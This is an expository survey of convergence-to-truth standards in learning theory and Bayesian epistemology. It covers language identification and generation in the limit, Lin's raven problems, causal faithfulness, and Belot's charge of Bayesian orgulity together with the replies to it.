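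An inquirer can often restore uniqueness by rewording the hypotheses, for example from "the curve is at most quadratic" to "the curve is exactly quadratic". But there is not always a strongest true hypothesis. Suppose the hypotheses about a coin are that its bias is within 1/k of 0.5, for k = 2, 3, 4, .... If the coin is fair, they are all true, and each is followed by a stronger one. Or suppose the hypotheses are "only fertiliser affects the yield, if anything does" and "only rainfall does, if anything does". If neither has any effect, both hypotheses are true and neither implies the other.

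The same problem arises for a learner who sees only sentences that belong to a language, because the set of all possible strings contains every sentence she will see. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) score a language by the chance that the next string falls outside it. The set of all strings always gets a perfect score, so they also define a stricter task, finding a best-scoring language with no smaller language inside it that scores equally well. Their method uses what Dana Angluin in 1980 called a tell-tale, a finite set of strings from a language that no smaller candidate language inside it contains in full. If some best-scoring language has a tell-tale and the data source can produce all of its strings, the method's chance of failure falls almost exponentially with the sample size.

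In Lin's own classification problem, the uniqueness condition fails when two classifiers tie for best. Suppose exactly half of all watermelons are tasty and the only classifiers are "always tasty" and "never tasty". Each is wrong half the time, so each has zero excess risk. A method that alternates between them forever has zero loss at every stage but never settles on one.

The natural method does not settle either. It chooses the classifier with fewer errors so far, which depends on whether the sample contains more tasty or more bland melons. The difference between the two counts is a random walk, which changes sign infinitely often with probability one. The chance that the method gives different answers after n melons and after 2n is about one in four, however large n is.

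The method would settle if it kept its current classifier until the other had made at least √(n ln n) fewer errors. If the classifiers are equally accurate, the lead reaches this margin only finitely many times, with probability one. If one is better, its lead grows in proportion to n, and the method eventually switches to it for good. However, if 51% of melons are tasty, the better classifier's average lead does not reach the margin until about 25,000 melons, so a method that holds the wrong classifier may keep it for a long time. The natural method already picks the better one 92% of the time after 5,000 melons, so someone who only wants to sort melons has no reason to prefer a method that settles.

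### Settling and staying correct

Different hypotheses can also describe the same thing. Two grammars may generate the same sentences, and two programs may compute the same function. Case and Smith (1983), in *Comparison of identification criteria for machine inductive inference*, distinguished two standards for this situation. Explanatory learning (EX) requires the learner to settle on one correct program. Behaviourally correct learning (BC) requires only that, from some point on, every program she outputs is correct, even if she keeps switching programs.

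Suppose a learner observes the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of a computable function f. She knows that f(0) is the number of a program that computes f correctly except on finitely many inputs, where it may return a wrong value or run forever. After n values, she can output a program that returns the observed values for the first n inputs and runs program f(0) on the rest. Once she has observed f at all the exceptions, every program she outputs is correct, but each differs from the one before.

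To settle, she would have to stop adding corrections. If she corrects program f(0) only when she catches it returning a wrong value, she may keep a faulty program forever, because on some inputs it may return nothing. If she instead corrects every input on which it is slow, she may never stop, because there may be infinitely many. No computable learner can settle on a correct program for every function of this kind. *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses* (2020) proves a similar gap for languages, even if each hypothesis is a program that decides which strings belong to the language.

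The difference between BC and EX learning disappears when there are no limits on computation. According to *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (2024), an unlimited learner can recognise when two of her conjectures describe the same structure and output a single standard description of it. No computer program can recognise this for every pair of programs. The difference reappears, even for unlimited learners, if a learner does not know what her hypotheses stand for. *Uniformity in learning structures* (2025) considers learners who output positions on a list of structures. For any known list, the two standards are equally achievable, but there is no general recipe for turning a BC learner into an EX learner when the list is unknown. If the recipe settles on position five, for example, changing the structure there can make its answer wrong while the BC learner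 still succeeds.

### Four standards in place of one

When several hypotheses are true, "the method converges to the truth" can mean at least four things:

- Settle on a truth: in every world, there is a true hypothesis that the method outputs at every stage from some point on.
- Stay among the truths: in every world, everything the method outputs from some point on is true, but it may keep changing its answer.
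- Find the simplest truth: in every world, the method settles on the smallest or strongest true hypothesis.
- Report the whole set: the method outputs sets of hypotheses, and in every world it settles on the set of all the true ones.

If the data are random, each of the four standards can be weakened to require success only with probability approaching one. If exactly one hypothesis is true in each world, all four are equivalent. Lin's three standards, applied unchanged to a problem with ties, only require a method to stay among the truths or get close to them, because they are defined only in terms of loss.

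The choice affects how strong a guarantee is possible. In the watermelon example, a method that reports the whole set must output both classifiers if exactly half of all melons are tasty, and otherwise only the better one. This is the fair coin problem, so no fixed number of melons is enough in every world. But if the user only wants a classifier whose risk is within five percentage points of the lowest, 2,397 melons are enough for 95% confidence, whatever share of melons is tasty.

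### When every hypothesis is false

Uniqueness also fails if no hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the inquirer considers only the biases 0.4 and 0.6 and gives each a credence of one half. Each head multiplies her odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After any number of tosses,

ln(posterior odds of 0.6 against 0.4) = (heads − tails) × ln 1.5.

The excess of heads over tails is a random walk. After 10,000 tosses its standard deviation is 100, and an excess of 100 gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor of one bias over the other. By then there is a 91% chance that she is more than 99% sure of one of the two biases. But with probability one the excess returns to zero infinitely often, and each time her credences return to one half. So she swings forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

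Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. Here the two biases tie at a divergence of about 0.02. If the coin's bias were 0.51, then 0.6 would be slightly closer, and her credence in it would go to one.

We can still judge such cases by truth if we subtract the lowest available loss from every hypothesis's loss. The two false biases then have zero loss, because both are true answers to the question of which candidate is closest. This gives us a tie instead of no true hypothesis, but it works only if some candidate is closest. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju show that if some language on a countable list attains the best score on that list, a learner's expected excess error can fall almost exponentially. They also show that if the languages only approach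 a best score that none of them reaches, there are lists for which no learner can guarantee any rate of improvement.

When a model is false, its estimates converge to the parameter value that fits best, which econometricians call the pseudo-true value. This may not be the value they wanted to know. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when it is a good guide to the true value. They assume that the researcher knows the exact distribution of the data, which sets aside sampling error.

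Suppose an economist wants to know how much a training programme would raise earnings on average across all workers. Two lotteries assigned places, and the model assumes that everyone benefits equally, so both lotteries should give the same estimate. Even with unlimited data, one estimate is $2,000 and the other is $4,000. If both count equally, the pseudo-true value is $3,000, which minimises the sum of squared differences from the two estimates. If the first counts three times as much, the pseudo-true value is $2,500. Each lottery shows only how the programme affected the people whose participation it changed, so the average for all workers could be $1,000 or $6,000.

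Andrews and colleagues work out which priors would make a Bayesian conclude that the pseudo-true value is the true one. She has to start by treating the model's error as negligible and, once the lotteries disagree, still believe that the error is as small as the data allow. Because slightly different priors do not lead to this conclusion, Andrews and colleagues hold that pseudo-true values are relevant to decisions only in special cases.

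The economist could instead limit how wrong the model can be, for example by assuming that the square root of the sum of squared misses is at most $2,000. The average effect then lies between $2,000 and $4,000. This range shrinks as the evidence against the model grows. Estimates of $2,500 and $3,500 would have given a wider range, from about $1,700 to $4,300, and estimates of $1,500 and $4,500 would have left no possible value.

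Andrews and colleagues propose a more sensible interval. It is centred on the pseudo-true value, and its width is proportional to how badly the model fits at that value, so it is twice as wide for estimates of $2,000 and $4,000 as for $2,500 and $3,500. It covers the truth with the stated probability, on average, under every prior in a certain class. This class excludes priors that make the model's errors likely to lean in a particular direction, so an economist who suspects that both lotteries overstate the benefit cannot rely on the interval.

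### Adding hypotheses during inquiry

A more obvious remedy for the woman with the coin is to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. On the standard Bayesian account she cannot do this, because a hypothesis outside her prior has credence zero and conditionalization never raises it. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism that lets reasoners add hypotheses later. In one version, a reasoner reserves some credence for hypotheses that nobody has formulated yet. She draws a new hypothesis's prior from this reserve, then treats the hypothesis as if it had been included from the start.

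de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, shows that reasoners who follow any of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions may fail to converge to the truth even after the true hypothesis has joined the set. The danger is an endless supply of hypotheses that fit the past too well. Suppose that after twenty tosses of a fair coin somebody suggests that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of one, and fairness gives them a probability of about one in a million. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis ends up with about as much credence as fairness. If the next toss refutes it, somebody can suggest another that fits all 21 tosses, and so on without end.

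De Heide's solution combines a limit on the priors of new hypotheses with a rule about old data. A reasoner has to act as if the new hypothesis had given the old data the same probability she did. The old data then neither support the hypothesis nor count against it, and convergence is guaranteed again. However, the rule also applies to good hypotheses. If the woman with the coin has seen 10,000 tosses when she adds the hypothesis that the coin is fair, that hypothesis gets no credit for fitting them far better than 0.4 or 0.6 does. Starting from a credence of 1%, it needs about 450 more tosses to reach 99%.

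### Problems without an agreed truth

In the training example there is a fact about the average effect, even if the data do not reveal it. In clustering, which means sorting objects into groups without any examples of correct sorting, there may be no such fact. Someone sorting bats, sparrows, whales and trout into two groups could separate the fliers from the swimmers, or the mammals from the rest, and no further observation of the animals would show that either grouping is the correct one. Lin therefore finds it unclear whether convergence standards can be extended to such problems, and quotes a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David on the lack of a "ground truth" for clustering.

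Lin's point that the most useful model is the true answer to a practical question suggests a partial solution. If a vet wants to know which animals are likely to respond to the same drugs, the question of how to group them has a true answer, and so there is a loss function for judging groupings. Without a purpose like this, a theorist can still pick a formula for how compact the groups are and look for the grouping that scores best. A method can converge to that grouping, but as with pseudo-true values, the result depends on a choice that the data don't determine.

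### Valid answers without identification

Some tasks are impossible only because they demand a single right answer. Gold's problem of identifying a language from its sentences, for instance, has no solution for many lists of candidates. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) instead require the learner to produce a string that belongs to the language and has not yet appeared in the data. They proved that for every countable list of infinite languages, some learner eventually produces only valid new strings, whatever order the data come in and without ever being told whether its strings are valid.

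In terms of the four standards, the hypotheses are now strings, and infinitely many are true. Reporting the whole set would mean identifying the language, which may be impossible. Settling on one string is impossible because every valid string eventually appears in the data and is then no longer new. But the learner can reach a point after which every string it outputs is true.

For example, let each language be a set of evenly spaced integers that either starts at some point and goes up forever or extends forever in both directions. An opponent can prevent identification much as in Gold's example, by showing 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 up", then adding −1 and continuing until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up", and so on. Producing new members is easier. A learner who has seen 3 and 7 can answer 11, because every language on the list that contains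 3 and 7 also contains 11.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner produces strings from what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it fits the data and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits. After seeing t strings, the learner considers the first t languages and produces a new string from the last critical one. The simpler method of using the first language that fits the data can fail, because a language that contains the true one and more may come earlier on the list, and no data will ever refute it.

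Suppose the n-th language consists of the multiples of n, and the true language is the multiples of 6. If the first twelve data are all multiples of 12, the last critical language is the multiples of 12. The learner has the wrong language, but the numbers she produces are still multiples of 6. When 18 appears, it refutes that language, and the last critical language becomes the multiples of 6.

The method works in general for a similar reason. If an earlier language does not contain the whole true language, the data will eventually include a string that refutes it. Once all such languages are refuted, the true language is critical. Any critical language further down the list must be a subset of the true language, so the learner produces only valid strings, although she may never know which language is the true one.

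For a finite list of candidates, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for generation, but not always for identification. Suppose the candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. As with the ravens, the next string may have odd length however many even-length strings the learner has seen. But she can produce even-length strings, which belong to both sets, from the start and never be wrong.

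A learner can succeed at this task while covering almost none of the language, for example by producing only powers of 10 when the language is all the positive integers. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measured coverage. Kleinberg and Wei ranked the strings by importance and counted what share of the first n strings in the language the learner produces before they appear in the data. In 2025 they found a method that guarantees a share of at least 1/8 in the long run, and they later raised this to 1/2. No deterministic learner can guarantee more, because an opponent who always shows the most important remaining string can take half of them, even from a learner who knows the language. Cai and colleagues found a simpler method that also guarantees 1/2, and showed that a learner who makes random choices can reach 1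 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the opponent has to fix the order of the data in advance.

Another way to relax Gold's task is to let the learner name several languages at once and count her as right if one of them is the true one. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, use the example of a list that contains the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. The learner needs two guesses here. She can succeed by always naming the set of all integers and the set that lacks only the first integer, in some fixed order, that has not yet appeared. If the list also contains every set that lacks two integers, she needs a third guess. In general, k guesses are enough exactly when the list can be divided into k parts, each learnable with one guess. Ordinary classification is different, because a learner with k candidate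 classifiers can test them on fresh examples and keep the best one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee is pointwise. For each language and each sequence of data, the learner eventually stops making mistakes, but there is no limit on how long that takes. In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) instead ask for one learner whose number of mistakes in T rounds, in the worst case over all languages and all data, is a fraction of T that goes to zero as T grows. Neither standard implies the other. For example, suppose the list consists of all the languages that contain all but finitely many strings. Some learner eventually stops making mistakes whichever language is true, but for any T, the true language may lack every string that she produced in the first T rounds.

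In the opposite case, the strings come in blocks of size one, two, three and so on, and each language may leave out one string from each block. A learner who uses up a large block before moving to another at least twice as large makes at most one mistake per block, so her mistakes become very rare. But she can never be sure she has made her last mistake. Li and colleagues also prove that if the list has finite Littlestone dimension d, some learner makes at most about d log(1 + T/d) mistakes. The corresponding limit for predicting labels is d, but in that setting the learner finds out after each prediction whether she was right.

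They also define a version of the task that has no true language. For each candidate language, they count how many of the learner's strings and how many of the data points fall outside it. The learner succeeds if, for every candidate, the first count exceeds the second by at most a fraction of T that shrinks to zero as T grows. For example, if 50 of 1,000 data points fall outside a language, up to roughly 50 of the learner's strings may fall outside it.

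Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju consider data drawn at random from a source that need not match any language on the list, and count a string as valid if the source could produce it. If no assumption relates the source to the list, then for every learner there is a source on which the learner fails at least 99% of the time at infinitely many sample sizes. But if the list is finite and the source can produce every string of at least one language on it, the learner's chance of failure can fall exponentially as the sample grows. This is possible even if the source also produces infinitely many strings outside every language on the list.

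## In which worlds a method may fail

Sometimes no method can succeed in every world, for example when the data source has no connection to the languages on a learner's list. An achievabilist then has to lower the standard from success in every world to success in most, and say which failures are excusable.

### The hidden white raven

The hard raven problem is the simplest case. In Lin's full version, an inquirer asks whether all ravens are black and examines one object at a time. Each object is a black raven, a white raven or not a raven. She assumes only that ravens don't change colour. This allows three kinds of world. In a Yes-world, all ravens are black. In an open No-world, she would eventually see a white raven. In a hidden No-world, white ravens exist but she would never see one, as if a demon kept hiding them from her.

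Every Yes-world has a hidden twin with the same endless data. As with the fair coin, a method gives the same outputs in both worlds and so fails in at least one of them. So no method converges to the truth in every world. Lin notes that no method can achieve even the weaker aim of outputting the true answer infinitely often and the false one only finitely often in every world.

The bold method fails only in the hidden worlds. A method that always outputs No succeeds in the hidden worlds and fails in all the Yes-worlds. Most people would prefer the bold method, but it is not obvious what makes its failures more acceptable.

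### Almost everywhere

Lin starts by treating two worlds as close if it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. A world in which the first white raven is the millionth object observed is therefore very close to one in which no white raven ever turns up. A set of worlds is negligible if, whatever the inquirer has seen so far, some further data would rule out every world in the set.

The h-worlds are the worlds in which a hypothesis h is true. A neighbourhood is the set of all h-worlds whose data begin with a given finite sequence. A set is nowhere dense among the h-worlds if every neighbourhood contains a smaller neighbourhood with no member of the set. Similarly, a straight line is nowhere dense in a plane because every disc contains a smaller disc that the line misses. A method converges to the truth almost everywhere if, for every hypothesis h, the h-worlds in which the method fails are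 nowhere dense among the h-worlds.

The bold method meets this standard. It succeeds in all the Yes-worlds and fails only in the hidden No-worlds. These are a negligible part of the No-worlds because, whatever the inquirer has seen, the next object could be a white raven, which would rule out every hidden world. The method that always outputs No does not meet the standard, because it fails in all the Yes-worlds, and the standard allows failure in only a negligible part of them.

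The standard treats each hypothesis separately because the inquirer hopes to succeed almost everywhere whichever hypothesis is true. If we put all the worlds into one space, the Yes-worlds would be negligible too, since a white raven could rule them all out at any time. The method that always outputs No would then pass. Lin mentions this other version and suggests meeting both, but only the version that separates the hypotheses favours Yes.

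### Two further conditions

Convergence almost everywhere still allows some absurd methods. One of Lin's examples outputs No as long as every object so far has been a black raven, and otherwise does what the bold method does. It therefore outputs No after a hundred black ravens, but Yes if a shoe comes next. The method fails in only one Yes-world, where every object ever observed is a black raven. That world counts as negligible because a shoe could always turn up.

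Lin therefore adds two conditions. The first is that a method have a maximal domain, meaning that no other method succeeds in all the same worlds and in some others too. This again applies the idea of dominance to a problem that no method can solve in every world. The second is stability, which requires a method to keep the truth once it has output it. Each of the three conditions excludes some method that the other two allow.

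| Method | Almost everywhere | Maximal domain | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: "Yes" until a white raven appears, then "No" | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Always "No" | Fails it | Meets it | Meets it |
| "No" while every object is a black raven, then as the bold method | Meets it | Meets it | Fails it |
| Suspend judgement while every object is a black raven, then as the bold method | Meets it | Fails it | Meets it |

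The method in the third row has a maximal domain because it succeeds in one world of each pair of twins. It is unstable because its answer would change from No to Yes and back to No if the observer saw ten black ravens, a shoe and a white raven. If the observer sees only black ravens, the method in the last row fails in both twin worlds, whereas the bold method succeeds in one of them.

Lin considers nine standards, each combining one of three requirements on where a method converges with one of three on how it converges. A method may have to converge everywhere, almost everywhere with a maximal domain, or just almost everywhere. It may also have to be perfectly monotonic (never outputting a falsehood), to be stable, or to meet no further condition. The three standards that require convergence everywhere are unachievable. So are the other two that require perfect monotonicity, for the same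 reason as in the original raven problem. The strongest of the four achievable standards requires convergence almost everywhere, a maximal domain and stability.

Any method M that meets this strongest standard must eventually output Yes, and keep doing so, if no white raven ever appears. It must also never output No before a white raven appears.

1. Suppose M outputs No before any white raven has appeared. Yes is still possible, and M fails in only a negligible part of the Yes-worlds. So some further data, still without a white raven, would lead M to output Yes. As in the earlier proof against counterinduction, M is then not stable, because the next object could be a white raven.
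2. M therefore never outputs No without having seen a white raven, and so it fails in every hidden world. The bold method succeeds in all the other worlds. If M failed in any of these, its domain would not be maximal. So M succeeds in every Yes-world.

Lin warns against the shorter argument that the inquirer may ignore the hidden worlds because they are negligible. Each world is negligible on its own, so by the same reasoning she could ignore them all. The hidden worlds remain possible, and if she is in one, the bold method will mislead her forever. Her excuse is that no method could avoid this without falling short of the standard somewhere else.

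### Hidden causes and hidden atoms

In *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, Lin and Zhang (2018) apply the same strategy to inferring causes from observational data. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its immediate causes. Under these assumptions, different causal structures can still produce the same distribution. Suppose exercise directly reduces weight but also increases appetite, which raises weight, and the two effects cancel exactly. Exercise and weight are then uncorrelated, although each is correlated with appetite. The same distribution could arise if exercise and weight each affected appetite and neither affected the other, so no method can be right in both cases.

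Researchers usually exclude the first case by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure and not from a cancellation. They defend this assumption by pointing out that violations have measure zero, so an exact cancellation would have probability zero if nature drew the strengths of the effects at random from a continuous range. Lin and Zhang object that infinitely many other assumptions also fail only on a set of measure zero, so the defence does not explain why anyone should assume faithfulness in particular.

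They drop the assumption and ask which worlds a good method has to give up. Their standard combines four conditions:

- Where the method succeeds, it does so with probability one after finitely many mistakes.
- For each causal hypothesis, it succeeds almost everywhere.
- Its domain is maximal.
- Its convergence is locally uniform, so that a low chance of error can survive small changes in the distribution.

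The last condition has the same role here as stability had in the raven problem. Lin and Zhang prove that some method meets all four conditions, and that any such method succeeds only in worlds that satisfy Judea Pearl's Minimality condition, which is weaker than faithfulness. A world violates Minimality if another causal structure would explain every independence that the true structure explains, and at least one more that actually holds. The world where the effects cancel violates Minimality because the rival structure also explains why exercise and weight are independent. A method that meets the four conditions therefore infers the rival structure, and is wrong if the effects do cancel.

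The comparison resembles the one between Yes-worlds and hidden worlds. Worlds with exact cancellations are a negligible part of the hypothesis that all three variables directly affect one another in some order, because almost any small change in the strengths of the effects destroys the cancellation. But every world with the rival structure has a twin in which all three variables are connected, so giving up the rival's worlds would mean giving up a whole hypothesis. Lin used the theorem in 2019 to argue that researchers may proceed as if the condition held, without having to believe it. The result doesn't restore the uniform guarantee that Robins and colleagues ruled out.

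Lin also applies the strategy to the physicist Jean Perrin's evidence for atoms. If atoms exist, scientists can estimate Avogadro's number, which measures how finely matter is divided, from the jittering of pollen in water. They can also estimate it from how the density of particles in a column of fluid falls with height. The two estimates must agree. If there are no atoms, the two numbers could have any values, and the worlds in which they agree are like a line in a plane. In a simplified model, the best methods infer atoms as long as the evidence is compatible with agreement. They fail only if there are no atoms and the numbers agree anyway. A method that stays agnostic whenever the numbers seem to agree fails in every world with atoms.

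These verdicts depend on how the inquirer divides the possibilities. Lin's very hard raven problem splits No into the hypothesis that white ravens exist but none will ever appear and the hypothesis that one will appear. The first consists of all the hidden worlds, so failing in all of them is no longer negligible, and no method converges almost everywhere. If a method did, there would be data after which it succeeded in every remaining Yes-world, and further data after which it also succeeded in every remaining hidden world. This is impossible because each remaining Yes-world has a hidden twin that produces the same data forever, and no method can succeed in both.

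Lin accepts that the theory offers no guidance here, because learning theory was never meant to answer a sceptic about the external world. This reply is reasonable for ravens but weaker for atoms. An opponent of atomism may seriously hold that matter has no atoms but behaves exactly as if it did. Once that is counted as a separate hypothesis, the argument for inferring atoms no longer works. It is strange that someone could lose a justification for believing in atoms just by asking a more detailed question.

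### Failure with probability zero

Bayesians excuse failure differently. Suppose a reasoner has some credence in a Yes-world and some in its hidden twin. If she keeps getting the data that both worlds produce, the ratio of her credences in Yes and No approaches the ratio of her prior credences in the two worlds. If those prior credences were equal, her credence in Yes approaches 50%, not certainty, however many black ravens she sees.

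Lin gives an example of a prior that meets the Bayesian version of the strongest standard. It assigns probability 1/2 each to Yes and No. Given Yes, each object is equally likely to be a black raven or a non-raven. Given No, each object is equally likely to be a black raven, a white raven or a non-raven. After n objects without a white raven, the reasoner's credence in Yes is 1/(1 + (2/3)ⁿ), which is about 98% after ten. This prior gives the hidden worlds zero probability in total, so the reasoner is certain from the start that she will converge to the truth.

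Such certainty is easy to have, however. Imagine someone whose prior gives positive probability to the world in which a white raven exists but she sees only black ones, and none to the world in which she sees the same ravens and all ravens are black. She too is certain that she will converge to the truth, because she is certain that if she sees only black ravens forever, a white one is hidden. Lin likewise objects to using this kind of certainty as a standard because it does not exclude counterinduction. Doob's theorem guarantees such certainty to every countably additive reasoner for questions that the endless data would settle.

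### Small in one sense and large in the other

The topological and probabilistic notions of smallness sometimes agree. According to *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024), violations of faithfulness are both nowhere dense and of measure zero for two common families of causal models.

For coin tosses, the two notions conflict. By the strong law of large numbers, the frequency of heads for a fair coin tends to one half with probability one. Yet the sequences with this property form a meagre set, which means that countably many nowhere dense sets cover it. For each N, the sequences in which the frequency of heads stays between 0.4 and 0.6 from toss N on form a nowhere dense set, because enough further heads will always take the frequency above 0.6. If 500 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, for example, another 251 heads are enough. Every sequence whose frequency tends to one half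 belongs to one of these sets.

Meagreness is a weaker condition than Lin's, which requires the set of sequences where a method fails to be nowhere dense. The sequences whose frequency of heads tends to one half form a meagre set, but not a nowhere dense one, because any finite sequence could continue with alternating heads and tails. Lin's standard would therefore not excuse a method that failed on all of them.

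But a nowhere dense set can also have a probability above one half. Divide the tosses of a fair coin into blocks of two, three, four and so on, and take the set of sequences in which no block is all heads. This set is nowhere dense because, after any finite number of tosses, the next full block could be all heads. Its probability is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)…, or about 58%. Convergence almost everywhere, in the topological sense, would by itself allow a method to fail on all of these sequences.

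A game helps to explain the conflict. Two players take turns extending a sequence of heads and tails, each adding as many tosses as they like. The second player can always keep the resulting infinite sequence out of a given set exactly when the set is meagre. For example, she can prevent the frequency of heads from tending to one half by adding heads on every turn until it exceeds 0.6. Meagre sets are the ones a player can avoid if she may interfere infinitely often, and no one interferes in this way when a fair coin is tossed.

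Failure can't be excused on every meagre set and also on every set of measure zero. As *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* notes, every set of real numbers divides into a meagre part and a part of measure zero, so a method could then fail everywhere and still be excused.

### Belot's charge of pride

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, uses this conflict against Bayesians. Suppose a reasoner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and must judge whether it is periodic. Any finite string of digits could begin a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. She succeeds if, from some point on, her credence that the sequence is periodic stays at one half or above when it is periodic, and below one half when it is not. Belot calls her open-minded if, whatever she has seen, some further digits would bring her credence to at least one half and others would bring it below.

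Some sequences make an open-minded reasoner change her mind infinitely often, because any string of digits can be followed by digits that raise her credence and then by digits that lower it. Belot shows that, in the topological sense, nearly every sequence has this effect. Any string of digits has a continuation that makes her switch at least k times, and later digits cannot undo those switches. For each k, the sequences on which she switches fewer than k times are therefore nowhere dense. The sequences on which she switches only finitely often are the union of these sets over all k, so they form a meagre set.

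The reasoner nevertheless assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which she fails. Belot thinks it would be sensible for her to believe that her method suits the problem but might still fail, and he objects that coherence forbids this. He does not blame her for the failure itself, since open-minded methods that are not Bayesian fail just as often.

Belot argues that Bayesians cannot dismiss these failures as sceptical fantasies, like the hidden raven, because observation eventually refutes every sequence except the true one. Bayesians could instead forbid open-minded priors. Belot objects with the example of someone who observes a possibly chaotic system, such as Saturn's moon Hyperion, to find out whether its behaviour is periodic. It seems odd that rationality should require her to think that some finite record would settle the question for good.

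Belot adds a case that affects every prior, open-minded or not. A forecaster announces each day the chance of snow on the next. She is certain that the average gap between her forecasts and the weather will go to zero, both over the days when she thinks snow likely and over the days when she thinks it unlikely. Yet the weather sequences on which this happens form a meagre set, which is a topologically small one.

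### Replies to Belot

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that the topological standard is self-defeating. If modesty forbids certainty about any meagre set, nobody may treat a coin as fair, because that involves certainty that the frequency of heads tends to one half. Requiring that meagre sets get probability zero is even worse. They prove that in a topologically typical sequence, the frequency of heads swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. A reasoner who followed this rule would be certain of this for every coin, whatever the data showed. They propose to judge modesty by whether shared evidence can bring people with rival opinions to agree on the truth.

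Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, respond that Belot never endorsed conditions this strong. That seems fair, because Belot had pointed out that every countably additive prior over such sequences gives probability one to some meagre set. Belot's complaint is about certainty on particular questions that someone might care about. Still, Cisewski and colleagues weaken this complaint. If it is typical in the same sense for a coin's frequency of heads never to settle, then a reasoner has little reason to expect failure just because it is typical.

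The conflict also doesn't arise for every question. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, proves that convergence is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not typical. An easy case is the question of whether a 1 will ever appear. If the prior gives every finite string positive probability, the reasoner can fail only on the sequence 000….

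Simon Huttegger argued in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that the worry largely disappears if we think of learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. His *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) develops a related idea using a version of probability theory that allows infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. The sequence of tosses now has a last member, infinitely far away. If a reasoner thinks the coin is fair, her credence that this last toss lands heads stays at one half after any ordinary finite number of tosses, so she is sure that ordinary data will not bring her close to the truth about it.

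Huttegger proves that a reasoner expects to converge exactly when she thinks she will learn practically everything there is to know about the hypothesis from ordinary finite data. She can therefore expect to converge on a long-run frequency but not on the result of the last toss, and the usual convergence theorem remains true. This answers the complaint that Bayesians can never doubt their own success. However, Huttegger also proves that the reasoner is practically certain to change her credence noticeably only finitely many times, so she is still sure that the endless switching in Belot's example will not happen to her.

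Adam Elga proposed the more radical response of giving up countable additivity and requiring only that credences add up for finitely many alternatives. In Elga's example, the reasoner thinks that either a coin will behave in any finite number of tosses as if its bias were 0.1 while its long-run frequency of heads is 0.9, or the reverse. If the observed frequency stays near 0.1 forever, she becomes more and more certain of the false hypothesis that the limit is 0.9. Cisewski and colleagues compare this to believing that the coin will change its bias at some moment that always lies in the future. They deny that she is humble, because at every stage she is practically certain that her credences are heading for the truth. Gong and colleagues (2021) call credences like hers deceptive, because they can converge to certainty in a falsehood.

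### Convergence without countable additivity

In 2021 Michael Nielsen asked what convergence requires without countable additivity. Nielsen studied a strong form, almost-uniform convergence. It requires that for any ε > 0 there is an event of probability below ε outside which the reasoner's credences approach the truth at a common rate. Nielsen's main theorem claimed that this holds exactly when her credences meet two conditions. First, for every event, there must be an event that finitely many observations would settle and that differs from the original with as small a probability as one likes. Second, her probabilities for the number of observations it takes a credence to first exceed a given threshold must be countably additive.

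In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (September 2026), Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe proved that the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Nielsen's proof chose the event to set aside after fixing how accurate the credences should be, but one event has to serve for every degree of accuracy. With countable additivity this makes no difference, because the reasoner can set aside an event of probability below ε/2 for the first degree of accuracy, ε/4 for the next and so on, and the union of these events has a probability below ε. Without countable additivity, the union of infinitely many improbable events can be certain, as in de Finetti's lottery.

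Khan and colleagues construct credences that meet both conditions and converge to the truth with probability one, but not almost uniformly. Nielsen inferred from the theorem that the two conditions guarantee convergence with probability one, but whether they do is still open. Khan and colleagues also give a new proof of Nielsen's claim that some credences without countable additivity converge almost uniformly. A reasoner who gives up countable additivity is therefore permitted, but not required, to doubt that she will reach the truth.

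### Whether smallness excuses a failure

A reasoner who gives a set of worlds prior probability zero has already dismissed them, so citing that probability to excuse a method's failure there will not persuade anyone who takes those worlds seriously. The excuse is better when the probabilities are chances that belong to the background assumptions. For example, the n^(−1/4) rule for the fair coin goes wrong if a fair coin lands heads forever, but anyone who accepts what a fair coin is also accepts that this has zero chance of happening, whatever her prior.

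Whether a set of worlds is topologically small depends on what further data could show, not on what is likely. Suppose the ornithologist hears credible but inconclusive reports that white ravens live in a valley nobody can enter. If white ravens outside the valley remain possible too, the hidden worlds are as negligible as before, and Lin's standard still leads her to the answer Yes, which she would be unwise to accept. The set W specifies only which worlds are possible, so it can't express that hidden ravens have become probable.

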